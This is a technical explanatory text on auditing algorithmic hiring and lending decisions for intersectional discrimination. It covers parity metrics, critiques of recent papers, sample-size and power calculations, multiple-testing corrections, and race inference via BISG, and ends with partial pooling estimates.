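The hiring tool selects 30.32% of all applicants, and Black women make up 8% of them. Their weighted gap is 0.08 × 0.123, or about 0.0099, so the tool passes with a tolerance of 0.01. Multiplied by the 10,000 applicants, that gap is about 99, which is how many more Black women the tool would have selected at the overall rate. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore lets any group lose up to 100 selections per 10,000 applicants, however small the group is.

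The interaction effect is a different kind of measure. An auditor can calculate the hiring tool's 18-point shortfall directly from the rates for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, in that order:

$$18 - 34 - 32 + 30 = -18 \text{ percentage points}.$$

| Metric | What it compares | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Worst impact ratio | Lowest rate with highest rate | 0.53 |
| Demographic disparity | One minus the worst impact ratio | 0.47 |
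| Differential fairness (ε) | Any two groups, for any outcome | 0.64 |
| Subgroup fairness | Each group with everyone, weighted by size | 0.0099 |
| Interaction effect | Actual rate with the additive prediction | −18 points |

An auditor can also apply the parity metrics to errors by replacing the selection rate with the true positive rate, the share of suitable applicants whom the tool selects, or the false positive rate, the share of unsuitable applicants whom it selects. In the false positive version of subgroup fairness, a group's weight is the share of all applicants who are unsuitable members of that group. If half of the Black women were unsuitable, their weight would be 0.04 instead of 0.08, and a gap of a given size would count half as much. Risk scores need a different requirement, such as multicalibration.

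### Kanubala and Valera's experiment

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether parity metrics detect intersectional discrimination specifically or just respond to any large gap. This is hard to test with real data because nobody knows how much of a real gap comes from each source, so they invented a lender whose discrimination they specified themselves.

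The five simulated datasets each contained 10,000 loan applicants. Virtual coin flips decided each applicant's sex and race. Applicants also had an education level, an income, savings, and a loan amount and duration, linked in plausible ways. For example, education affected income, which affected savings. Three coefficients controlled how strongly sex, race and the combination of the two influenced the lender's decisions.

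| Dataset | Sex | Race | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single characteristic | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera scored the lender's decisions with four metrics: demographic disparity, subgroup fairness, slift and elift. Slift is differential fairness applied to recorded decisions. Elift compares each group with the overall rate instead of with other groups, and would be 0.52 for the hiring tool. The unbiased data scored lowest, followed by the single-characteristic, intersectional, additive and compounded data.

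They then varied one kind of bias at a time. All four scores rose steadily as the interaction grew stronger, and they rose in much the same way as additive bias increased, so either kind of bias could produce a given score. They also trained a standard prediction model on three quarters of each dataset and applied eight metrics to its predictions for the remaining quarter. The model was about 94% accurate on every dataset. Scores were again highest where there was additive bias, and some metrics, including demographic disparity, showed a disparity even in the unbiased data.

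The paper concludes that existing metrics respond more to additive than to intersectional discrimination, and that audits using them may underestimate harm that arises only from a combination of characteristics. It also concludes that prediction models can amplify bias, and recommends causal methods that would separate the effects of each characteristic from the effect of the combination.

Kanubala and Valera report only rescaled scores, in which each metric's lowest value across the five datasets is 0 and its highest is 1. The lowest-scoring dataset gets a zero whatever its raw score was, so the near-zero scores for the unbiased decisions don't show that the metrics avoid false alarms. The rescaled scores are also weak evidence that the model amplified anything.

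### Where the result holds and where it doesn't

The finding that parity metrics don't distinguish additive from intersectional discrimination is correct, and it can be shown without an experiment. Suppose three lenders each receive applications from four groups of equal size.

| Approval rates and scores | Additive | Only Black women lose | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 40% | 28% |
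| White women | 34% | 40% | 40% |
| Black men | 34% | 40% | 40% |
| Black women | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Worst impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Differential fairness (ε) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Largest weighted gap | 0.015 | 0.0225 | 0.015 |
| Interaction effect | 0 | −12 points | −24 points |

The worst impact ratio and ε are the same for all three lenders because they depend only on the highest and lowest rates, so an auditor can't use them to tell one kind of discrimination from another.

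The claim that metrics respond *more* to additive discrimination is doubtful. In the table, the ratio metrics do not respond more to either kind of discrimination, and the weighted gap is larger for the lender who disadvantages only Black women than for the additive lender. The order of scores in the experiment probably reflects how much bias of each kind went into the data. Kanubala and Valera did not make the gaps the same size across datasets.

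A bigger problem is that their definition of intersectional discrimination requires both an interaction effect and no difference in average rates between women and men or between Black and white people. With four groups of equal size, only the crossover pattern qualifies, in which Black women have the same rate as white men, and Black men have the same rate as white women. This is a milder version of the extreme case from Kearns and colleagues, and few people would consider it the typical form of discrimination against Black women.

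A lender who disadvantages only Black women also lowers the averages for women and for Black people, so by the strict definition this is compounded discrimination. The same is true of the paper's own intersectional dataset, because its combination coefficient changes outcomes only for Black women. The hiring tool would not count as intersectional either, since its treatment of Black women puts the women's average 1.3 points below the men's and the Black average 3.4 points below the white average.

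Even the Parris case, which Kanubala and Valera call a clear example of intersectional discrimination, does not meet the definition. Only older gay employees could not secure a survivor's pension for a partner, but this made gay employees as a whole less likely to secure one than straight employees. A more useful test is whether people with only one of the characteristics are worse off than people with neither. In the hiring example, white women and Black men both do better than white men.

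### Differences, ratios and log-odds

A weakness of the interaction effect is that its size and even its direction can depend on how the auditor calculates it. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white men, 30% of white women and 30% of Black men. If the effects of race and sex simply combined, the expected rate for Black women would be 10% if the auditor subtracts 20 percentage points for each characteristic, but 18% if the auditor multiplies 50% by 0.6 for each. An actual rate of 15% would be higher than expected under the first method and lower than expected under the second.

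- On the difference scale, each characteristic costs 20 points, so the prediction is 10%.
- On the ratio scale, each characteristic multiplies the rate by 0.6, so the prediction is 18%.
- On the log-odds scale, which many statistical models use, the prediction is about 15.5%. (The odds are the chance of selection divided by the chance of rejection.)

If the tool actually selected 14% of Black women, that rate would be higher than predicted on the difference scale and lower than predicted on the other two. Two auditors looking at the same decisions could therefore disagree, with one reporting that being both Black and a woman reduced the disadvantage and the other reporting that it increased it.

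The original hiring example does not have this problem, because all three methods predict a rate of about 36% for Black women, double the real figure. But it does affect Kanubala and Valera's work. They define interaction by differences in approval rates, but they add bias inside a formula where equal additions do not change approval rates equally. Their additive dataset may therefore contain some interaction by their own definition.

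The law gives little guidance on which scale to use. The four-fifths rule uses ratios, but it concerns gaps between groups rather than interactions, and none of the leading judgments on combined discrimination specifies how to calculate an interaction. An auditor who reports an interaction should name the scale and check whether the result holds on the others.

### Whether a claimant needs an interaction effect

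Courts that accept combined claims have not usually asked whether the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. In Frappied, the Tenth Circuit revived a disparate impact claim based on figures for women over forty without asking this about sex and age. South Africa's Constitutional Court did no such calculation in Mahlangu. A disparate impact claim starts from how far the group's results fall short of other people's, which a parity metric measures reasonably well. The complaint that these metrics measure gaps and not their sources therefore has less force for disparate impact than for disparate treatment, where the claimant has to show why the employer acted.

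Looking only for interaction effects would also miss real harm. The additive lender in the table takes six percentage points off women's approval rate and six off Black people's, with no interaction effect. Women average 31% and men 37%, an impact ratio of 0.84, and the figures by race are the same, so the lender passes both single-characteristic checks. Only a direct comparison of the combined groups shows that Black women's approval rate is 0.70 of white men's, below the four-fifths threshold.

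The source of a gap matters more when the employer or lender has to defend it, because, as Roy and colleagues point out, whether discrimination is additive or intersectional affects which justifications are available. Their example of additive discrimination is a minimum height for security jobs, since height varies separately by sex and by nationality. For intersectional discrimination, they use a ban on headscarves, which specifically affects Muslim women.

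### Testing each ground separately or both together

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) examines individual applicants instead of group rates. For each potential complainant, the method finds a set of similar people who share the protected characteristic and a set who don't, then compares how often the system rejected each set. It also allows for the characteristic's effects on a person's record. If a causal model suggests that a woman earning $35,000 would have earned about $51,000 as a man, the method compares her with men who earn about $51,000.

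They applied this to survey data on 21,790 US law school applicants. Their invented admission rule considered only grades and test scores, and it admitted 505 people. To count as a case of multiple discrimination, a nonwhite woman had to come out worse in two separate tests, one by race and one by sex. To count as a case of intersectional discrimination, she had to come out worse in one test that compared nonwhite women with everyone else.

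With 15 people in each comparison set, the pair of tests identified 8 nonwhite women and the single combined test identified 130, including all 8. With sets of 250, the counts were 40 and 199. Alvarez and Ruggieri present this as the first evidence for legal scholars' concern that a law recognizing only multiple discrimination will miss intersectional discrimination.

They acknowledge that the procedures themselves account for some of the difference. The procedures may account for most of it, because meeting two conditions is harder than meeting one. The average rejection rates for the women whom only the combined test identified show what happened.

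| Test | Similar applicants in the protected group | Comparison applicants |
|---|---|---|
| By sex | 96% | 94% |
| By race | 93% | 23% |
| Nonwhite women against everyone else | 93% | 1% |

On average, these women had strong evidence of race discrimination and almost none of sex discrimination. The sex test caused them to fail the pair, but EU law does not require a claimant to prove both grounds. Even after Parris, they could bring a claim based on race alone, and Alvarez and Ruggieri themselves note that lawyers advise claimants to rely on the dominant ground. The experiment is good evidence against requiring proof on every ground, but much weaker evidence of a disadvantage specific to nonwhite women. All the counts also depend on the causal model being roughly right.

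### Whether small groups should count for less

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) proposes three conditions for a good metric. "Minimal justice" means the standard must not be lower for disadvantaged groups than for others. "Consistent conceptualization" means the formula must apply its underlying idea of fairness, such as equality, without exceptions. "Incentive compatibility" means an organization must not be able to improve its score by collecting less data or by making predictions it knows are wrong. Equal selection rates fail the last condition because an employer can equalize them by knowingly choosing unsuitable applicants.

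Their main objection to subgroup fairness is that weighting by size lowers the standard for small groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, a tool can never fail the test over its treatment of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, because no gap can exceed 100 percentage points. Tools can also pass despite large gaps for somewhat larger groups. If the hiring tool selected 30% of applicants overall and rejected every member of a group of 300, the weighted gap would be only 0.009, which is within the tolerance.

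The weighting can also reward an employer for having less data. If fifty more Black women applied and the tool selected nine of them, their selection rate would still be 18%, but the weighted gap would rise to 0.0104 and the tool would fail. If the employer instead lost a random half of its records on Black women, the weighted gap would fall to about 0.005. Himmelreich and colleagues found the same perverse incentive in tests on standard datasets.

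Kearns and colleagues have a statistical defense: they included the weight because estimation requires it. The typical chance error in a rate based on *n* people is proportional to 1/√*n*. In a sample of *N* people, a group with share α has α*N* members, so the error in its rate grows rapidly as α shrinks. Multiplying by α reverses this:

$$\alpha \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha N}} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{N}}.$$

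The error in the weighted gap shrinks as the group gets smaller, so an auditor can use one sample to check a very large set of groups without chance outcomes for a few people causing a false alarm.

This defense is correct, but the moral objection remains. The weighted gap for a tiny group is easy to estimate because it is close to zero whatever happens to the group. As a count of lost opportunities, it could help a regulator decide which tools to investigate first. It would make a poor legal standard, because a Black woman's right to fair treatment doesn't depend on how many other Black women applied. Reporting the unweighted gap with a margin of error seems better, because a small sample then makes the auditor less certain without making the standard more lenient.

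Himmelreich and colleagues suggest similar metrics, but replace equality with a minimum level that every group must reach. Their "pessimist's" metric is the highest level that the data show every group very probably reaches, and their "optimist's" metric is the highest level that the data can't rule out. For the hiring tool's selection rates, these would be 15.8% and 20.2%, both determined by the data on Black women. Himmelreich and colleagues admit that the optimist's metric may still discourage data collection, since a small sample rules out very little. A minimum level also fits awkwardly with discrimination law, which is about comparisons. For example, a tool that selected 18% of every group would score about the same as this one.

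### Kong's critique

Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, objects to parity metrics altogether. Kong argues that researchers have focused on intersecting attributes, such as being Black and being a woman, when Crenshaw's idea was about how racism and sexism work together. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) discusses how papers on AI fairness often treat parity between subgroups as all that intersectionality means.

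In the hiring example, the employer could add points to Black women's scores until the tool selected 34% of them, and every metric in this section would improve. But the tool might still penalize the same career gaps and job titles, and whatever had kept Black women out of better jobs would be unchanged. Kong regards parity as only a weak form of fairness, and wants AI developers to aim for a stronger form of fairness that takes oppression into account.

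Kong also poses a dilemma, summarized in *Unfairness in AI* (2022) on the Blog of the APA. Auditors who want parity among all groups must keep dividing them, from Black women to working-class Black women to disabled working-class Black women, until each group is a single person. If they stop earlier, they have to choose which groups to protect, and a system can treat the others badly. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from six characteristics already.

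In a lawsuit, the claimant names the combination of characteristics, but an auditor often has no complaint to start from. The auditor then has to judge which groups are likely to face serious disadvantage, and must base that judgment on history and social research. Kong's structural objection is also sound, but it is a reason to supplement parity measurements rather than abandon them. Someone who sees the 18% rate has a reason to find out which résumé features the tool penalizes and why Black women have them more often.

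Auditors also have to decide who counts as a Black woman. Roy and colleagues note that machine learning researchers usually treat race as a fixed attribute, whereas European law can also cover categories that other people impose. They suggest asking people to describe themselves where identity matters, and using other people's judgments where the concern is stereotyping. If the hiring tool learned from recruiters who were biased against names that sounded Black to them, it could disadvantage a woman with such a name even if she did not report her race as Black. An audit based on self-reported race would then count her in the wrong group.

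## How small groups and missing data limit an audit

The metrics so far assume that each group's rate is known. In practice, auditors have to estimate the rates from the people who happened to apply, often without knowing everyone's race or sex. The hiring example has 800 Black women applicants and complete records, but few employers have either.

### How groups multiply

With *n* yes-or-no characteristics there are 2ⁿ full combinations, so race and sex give 4, and adding disability gives 8. An auditor who also checks partial combinations, such as disabled women of any race, has 3ⁿ − 1 groups to examine, because each characteristic can be present, absent or ignored. With ten characteristics, that is 59,048 groups instead of 1,024.

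Many characteristics have more than two values. Himmelreich and colleagues get their 2,592 European groups by combining three yes-or-no characteristics with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. They think the figure may be too low, because it leaves out age and Europe has more than nine ethnic groups. If 10,000 applicants were spread evenly over these groups, each would have about four people.

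The average group size can greatly overstate the number of people in minority groups. Suppose 20% of applicants have each of five characteristics, independently of the others. In a pool of 10,000 applicants, the 32 possible combinations average about 312 people each, but only about three people have all five characteristics.

### The hiring tool with 200 applicants

Suppose the hiring tool screens 200 applicants in the same proportions as before. It selects 3 of the 16 Black women (19%) and 8 of the 24 Black men (33%). The impact ratio is 0.56, well below the four-fifths threshold, but it would have been 0.94 if the tool had selected two more Black women.

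A 95% confidence interval shows which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with a result like this. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small groups. For an observed rate *p̂* among *n* people, with *z* = 1.96, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If a tool selects three out of 16 Black women, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for their selection rate runs from about 7% to 43%, which includes the 34% rate for Black men. The simpler textbook interval would start below zero. With the original 800 Black women, the Wilson interval runs from 15.5% to 20.8%. A tool that gave Black women the same 34% chance as Black men would still select three or fewer out of 16 about 15% of the time.

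This does not rule out discrimination by the tool, because the interval also includes 7%, about a fifth of the rate for Black men. In its tests, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) detected the same 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends reporting a small group's result as unresolved when no gap is detected. That seems right, because a finding of "no disparity" among 16 people mostly reflects the size of the sample.

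Some groups are too small for an audit to show a statistically significant disadvantage, even if the system rejects every member. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "no-power" zone. If a system rejects 90% of everyone, a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 people for the result to be significant. At that size, the probability that all of them would be rejected by chance is about 2.5% (0.9³⁵). The hiring tool rejects about 70% of applicants, so the same calculation gives a minimum of roughly 11 people.

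### How many people a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a disparity of a given size when it exists. Auditors often aim for 80%. To find the sample size that achieves this, suppose the true selection rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and there are *m* people in each group. The typical chance error in the measured gap, called the standard error, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{m}}.$$

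If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as a finding. Measured gaps scatter around the true gap, and 80% of them are higher than a point 0.84 standard errors below it. Power is therefore 80% when the true gap equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *m* gives

$$m = \frac{2.80^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

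For rates of 18% and 34%, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.372 / 0.0256, or about 114 people per group. Black women are 8% of the pool, so the auditor needs about 1,425 applicants to include 114 of them. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the formula for groups of unequal size. Black men are 12% of the pool, so an auditor who uses all of them needs only about 1,140 applicants.

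Smaller gaps need far more data, because the size of the gap enters the formula as a square.

| Rate for Black women (Black men: 34%) | Impact ratio | People needed per group | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.53 | 114 | 1,425 |
| 22% | 0.65 | 216 | 2,700 |
| 27.2% | 0.80 | 717 | 8,960 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 2,131 | 26,600 |

An audit needs nearly 9,000 applicants to reliably detect the disparity in a tool exactly on the four-fifths threshold, more than most employers will ever screen for one type of job.

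With 200 applicants, an audit has only about a 22% chance of detecting the original gap. The true gap is 16 points, but the measured gap would have to reach about 27 to be statistically significant. A small audit that finds a significant disparity will therefore tend to exaggerate it, and the employer's experts will probably point this out.

The usual test starts from the assumption that the tool is fair, so a small sample favors the employer. Himmelreich and colleagues compare this to "innocent until proven guilty" and discuss a version that reverses the burden of proof. Singh and colleagues suggest that companies might prefer the reversed test for internal audits, since it would let them conclude that a model is fair. With 16 Black women in the pool, the employer could not show that the tool is fair under the reversed test either.

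### Why error rates need more data

A selection rate is calculated from all applicants, but a true positive rate uses only the suitable ones. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audits of clinical risk models, points out that the relevant sample size for this metric is the number of positive cases in the smaller group, not the group's total size. If half of the applicants are suitable, detecting a difference between true positive rates of 18% and 34% takes 228 people per group instead of 114, and about 2,850 applicants in total.

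Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000. It predicts this for 44% of white people and 35% of Black people, a gap that an auditor can detect with 855 people. The gap in true positive rates is larger, at 79% against 68%, but detecting it takes 1,379 people. Both sample sizes assume that the auditor can choose how many people to sample from each group. Because Black people make up only 7% of the data, an auditor sampling at random would need about four times as many people for the first comparison.

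An employer can observe how well the people it hired do the job, but not how the people it rejected would have done. Its records therefore don't show which applicants a hiring tool wrongly rejected. To find out, the auditor would have to get someone to assess rejected applicants independently, which is expensive, and the cost grows with every group the audit covers.

### Testing many groups at once

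If an auditor makes *k* independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and no group is at a disadvantage, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. With 26 separate groups, as in a simulated audit in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), that chance is 74%. With 2,592 groups, the auditor should expect about 130 false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 26 groups, each comparison then has to meet a threshold of about 0.2%, and the number of people needed to detect a difference between 18% and 34% rises from 114 to about 226 per group. For 2,592 groups, it rises to about 380. The correction more than triples the number needed per group, but the number of groups is a bigger problem, since finding 380 people in each of 2,592 groups would take nearly a million applicants even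 if every group were the same size.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real disparity) and sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value's threshold is 5% times its rank divided by *m*. The auditor finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold, then flags that group and all those before it. Suppose four groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three groups. Bonferroni would compare each p-value with 0.0125 and flag only the first group.

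The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of making any false accusation, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of accusations that are false. In *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of audits of language models, Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects than Bonferroni, but a much lower proportion of its flags were correct. A method that compared each group with the most privileged one did far worse. It raised a false alarm in every dataset with no planted effects, and only about 1% of its flags were correct.

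A regulator choosing which employers to investigate can probably tolerate some false positives, but an auditor whose report names a single employer has more reason to use the stricter correction. An auditor who commits in advance to one comparison needs no correction. Detecting a gap between Black women and Black men takes 114 people per group if the auditor chose that comparison before seeing the data, and about twice as many if the auditor found the same gap by searching through 26 groups.

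### Whether single-characteristic results can fill the gap

Single-characteristic groups are much larger than combined groups, so it would help if their results limited how badly a combined group could be doing. Molina and Loiseau (2022) show in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* that they do if the characteristics are independent of each other both in the whole pool and among the people who receive each decision.

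If both conditions hold, a combined group's rate follows from the single-characteristic rates. By Bayes' rule, the rate for Black women is the overall selection rate, multiplied by Black women's share of the selected applicants and divided by their share of all applicants. Independence lets the auditor split each share into a part for race and a part for sex, which gives

$$\frac{\text{rate for Black applicants} \times \text{rate for women}}{\text{overall rate}} = \frac{27.6\% \times 29.7\%}{30.3\%} \approx 27\%.$$

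The worst impact ratio for any combined group could then be no lower than the product of the two single-characteristic ratios, 0.89 × 0.96, or about 0.85. The actual figures are 18% and 0.53.

The bound fails in the hiring example because neither condition holds. Men are 60% of the Black applicants and 50% of the white applicants, so race and sex are not quite independent in the pool. The difference is much greater among those selected, where men are 74% of the Black people but only 48% of the white people. In the extreme case from Kearns and colleagues, the first condition holds perfectly, but every Black person the classifier accepts is a man.

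The second condition nearly assumes what the audit is meant to test, since a tool that treats Black women unusually badly will make race and sex dependent among the people it selects. For yes-or-no decisions, the exact result applies only if at least one of race and sex is unrelated to the decision. If both were related to the decision but independent of each other among the selected and among the rejected, they would be correlated in the whole pool, which would violate the first condition. Molina and Loiseau say that the conditions are too strong to expect in practice.

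They also prove a bound that does not need independence. It adds a penalty, *s\**, for how far the characteristics are from independent, and it allows exceptions. Imagine drawing two random people who received the same decision and comparing how often their groups receive it. For all but a share δ of such draws, the gap on the logarithmic ε scale is at most

$$\text{sum of the single-characteristic gaps} + \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,s^*}{\sqrt{\delta}}.$$

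For the hiring tool, the sum is 0.16 and *s\** is about 0.27. With δ at 10%, the value Molina and Loiseau use in their experiments, the bound is about 2.6, which would allow one group's rate to be thirteen times another's. Even this bound may not cover Black women, because draws that pair a selected Black woman with another selected applicant make up less than 3% of the total and could all be among the exceptions.

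In tests on US census data with eight characteristics at a time, the sum of the single-characteristic gaps was, on average, reasonably close to the worst combined gap. However, Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that the guaranteed bounds were loose. An auditor might use the sum as a first guess, but for the hiring tool it would be 0.16, far below the actual ε of 0.64.

### When race or sex is missing

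All of these calculations assume the auditor knows which group each person belongs to. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that run audits don't have complete demographic data. Some never collected it, some have inconsistent records, and some asked people who declined to answer. The law can also limit what they collect. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) gives the example of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which originally restricted lenders' collection of such data in order to prevent deliberate discrimination.

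Missing answers shrink combined groups more than single ones. If 80% of applicants state their race and 80% independently state their sex, only 64% state both. When answers are missing at random, the audit loses precision, but its estimates are still right on average.

Missing data is a bigger problem when it is related to the outcome. Suppose the employer asks about race and sex after announcing its decisions, and 90% of the selected Black women reply but only 50% of the rejected ones do. The auditor then sees about 130 selections among 458 Black women, a selection rate of 28% when the true rate is 18%. If everyone else replied, the impact ratio would be 0.83, and the tool would pass the four-fifths rule. A larger sample with the same pattern of replies would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong rate.

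### Inferring race from names and addresses

When race is missing, US auditors often estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts from the racial makeup of people with a given surname in census data and adjusts for where the person lives. Suppose 60% of the people with a surname are Black and 40% are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighborhood. The probability that the applicant is Black is then

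$$\frac{0.6 \times 3}{0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 1} \approx 82\%.$$

A later version, BIFSG, also uses first names. An auditor can either assign each person to their most likely group or divide each person across groups by probability, so that this applicant counts as 0.82 of a Black applicant. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes a working audit system, uses the second method because assigning people to a single group adds error.

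*STRATA* (2025) reports an overall error rate of 15.1% for BISG on Florida voter data. Errors of this kind can bias an audit's results as well as add noise. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that the measured rate for an inferred group is a weighted mixture of the true rates of everyone the method put in that group. Among 1.85 million North Carolina voters, BIFSG labeled 65% of Black people as Black and 32% as white, and it labeled 7% of white people as Black.

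Suppose an auditor of the hiring tool knew everyone's sex but inferred race, correctly labeling 65% of the Black applicants and mislabeling 7% of the white ones. The 800 people labeled as Black women would be 520 Black women and 280 white women, so their selection rate would be

$$\frac{520 \times 18\% + 280 \times 32\%}{800} = 22.9\%.$$

The rate for people labeled as Black men would be 32.9%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.53 to 0.70, and the interaction effect would shrink from 18 points to about 11. Detecting the smaller gap would take about 309 people per group, nearly three times as many as with accurate records.

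This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to who gets selected, but they often are related. Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their postal area, age and sex. By self-reported race, premiums for Black voters were $2.66 a month higher than for white voters. Mixing alone would have shrunk that gap to $1.71, but the gap by inferred race was $3.42. BIFSG tends to assign people to the largest group in their neighborhood, and premiums also depend on the neighborhood, so the errors exaggerated the gap. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the measured gaps were too small. An auditor without self-reported data can't easily tell whether a measured gap is too large or too small.

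A statistical correction called BIRDiE can remove the bias, mainly on the condition that the outcome is unrelated to the name among people of the same race in the same place (*ℓBISG*, 2026). A hiring tool that penalizes names that sound Black violates this condition, so the correction is least reliable for one of the kinds of discrimination an auditor most wants to find. It doesn't always work in other cases either. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), it overcorrected and produced a bias in the opposite direction. Inferring race with a language model reduced the errors tied to neighborhood for Black voters, but hardly at all for Hispanic and Asian voters.

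### Why inference can be worse for combined groups

Surnames carry different information about women and men because many women take their husband's name. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared BIFSG's estimates with the self-reported race of more than 38 million voters in six southern states.

| Correctly classified | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
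| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |

An audit by race and sex would therefore have worse data on Asian and Hispanic women than on men of the same groups, though not on Black women. To test whether marriage was responsible, Dasanaike looked up women's earlier surnames in old North Carolina records. BIFSG correctly classified 10.9% of Hispanic women who shared a surname with a partner of another race when it used their current surname, and 50.6% when it used their earlier one. For Asian women in such couples, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 40.1%. Leaving these women out roughly halved the difference between women and men for Asian voters and reduced it by about 40% for Hispanic voters, so married names explained only part of it.

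The Asian women whom BIFSG misses also differ from those it finds. Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35% of those with a white partner were Democrats, compared with 52% of those with an Asian partner. BIFSG labels many of the women with white partners as white, so its estimates for Asian women rely too heavily on those with Asian partners. Even with the BIRDiE correction, the estimated gap in party support between Asian women and men was 9.4 points, compared with a true gap of 5.2.

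Dasanaike derives a formula for this bias. Let *m* be the share of a group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race. Let *a*ₘ be the average probability that the method assigns these women to their own race, *a*ₒ the same probability for the group's other women, and δ the difference in average outcome between the other women and those with such surnames. If the auditor weights each woman by her probability, the women with such surnames make up a share *w* of the estimate, where

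$$w = \frac{m\,a_m}{m\,a_m + (1-m)\,a_o}.$$

Leaving aside people from other groups whom the method wrongly includes, the bias is the difference between these women's true share and their share of the estimate, multiplied by δ:

$$\text{bias} = (m - w)\,\delta.$$

Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of Asian women with such surnames and 20% of other Asian women, and that the two probabilities are 0.15 and 0.65. If 13% of Asian women have such surnames, roughly the share Dasanaike found, the measured selection rate is about 1 point too low. If half do, it is about 3 points too low. Women in small groups more often marry outside them, so the bias tends to be largest where the group is smallest and the auditor already has the least data. In estimates of Asian women's party support, the predicted bias was 3.0 to 4.1 points in states such as Montana and Wyoming, but 0.9 in California and 0.7 in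 New York.

No single correction suits every combined group. For women who share a surname with a partner, using an earlier name, or no surname if an earlier one was unavailable, reduced the error in the party gap among Asian voters from 4.2 points to 1.2. But surnames help predict Black women's race, and the same correction increased the error in the turnout gap between Black women and men from 0.3 points to 1.0. Dasanaike recommends that researchers who infer race report how much their results change when they replace or omit married women's surnames.

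## Estimating and testing disparities in small groups

In the audit of 200 applicants, the hiring tool selected 3 of the 16 Black women. If the auditor can't find more applicants, they can either use data from the other 184 to improve the estimate of Black women's selection rate, or leave the estimate alone and use a test designed for small numbers. Both approaches rely on assumptions, which can determine the result when the group has only 16 people.

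### Partial pooling

Partial pooling estimates a small group's rate using data from related groups as well as its own. Suppose a tool selects about 30% of most groups but none of the five people in one group. That group's true rate is probably not zero, and an estimate between zero and 30% will usually be closer. Partial pooling therefore moves each group's observed rate toward the average, and moves the smallest groups' rates furthest.

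Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, compared several ways of doing this. One of the simplest, empirical Bayes, uses the formula

$$\text{estimate} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}\,(\text{observed rate} - \mu).$$

Here *n* is the size of the group, μ is a weighted average of all the groups' rates, and σ² is the variance of a single decision, so σ²/*n* measures how much the group's observed rate varies by chance. The remaining term, τ², measures how much the true rates vary between groups. If they vary a lot, the fraction is close to one and each group's estimate stays close to its observed rate. If they hardly vary, every group's estimate is close to μ.

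The auditor has to estimate τ² from the same data. The method adds up the squared distances between the *k* groups' rates, *Z*, and the overall rate, *r*, weighted by group size. It then subtracts the scatter that luck alone would produce, and sets τ² to zero if nothing is left. With *N* people in total,

$$\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_g n_g (Z_g - r)^2 - (k-1)\,\sigma^2}{N - \sum_g n_g^2/N}\right).$$

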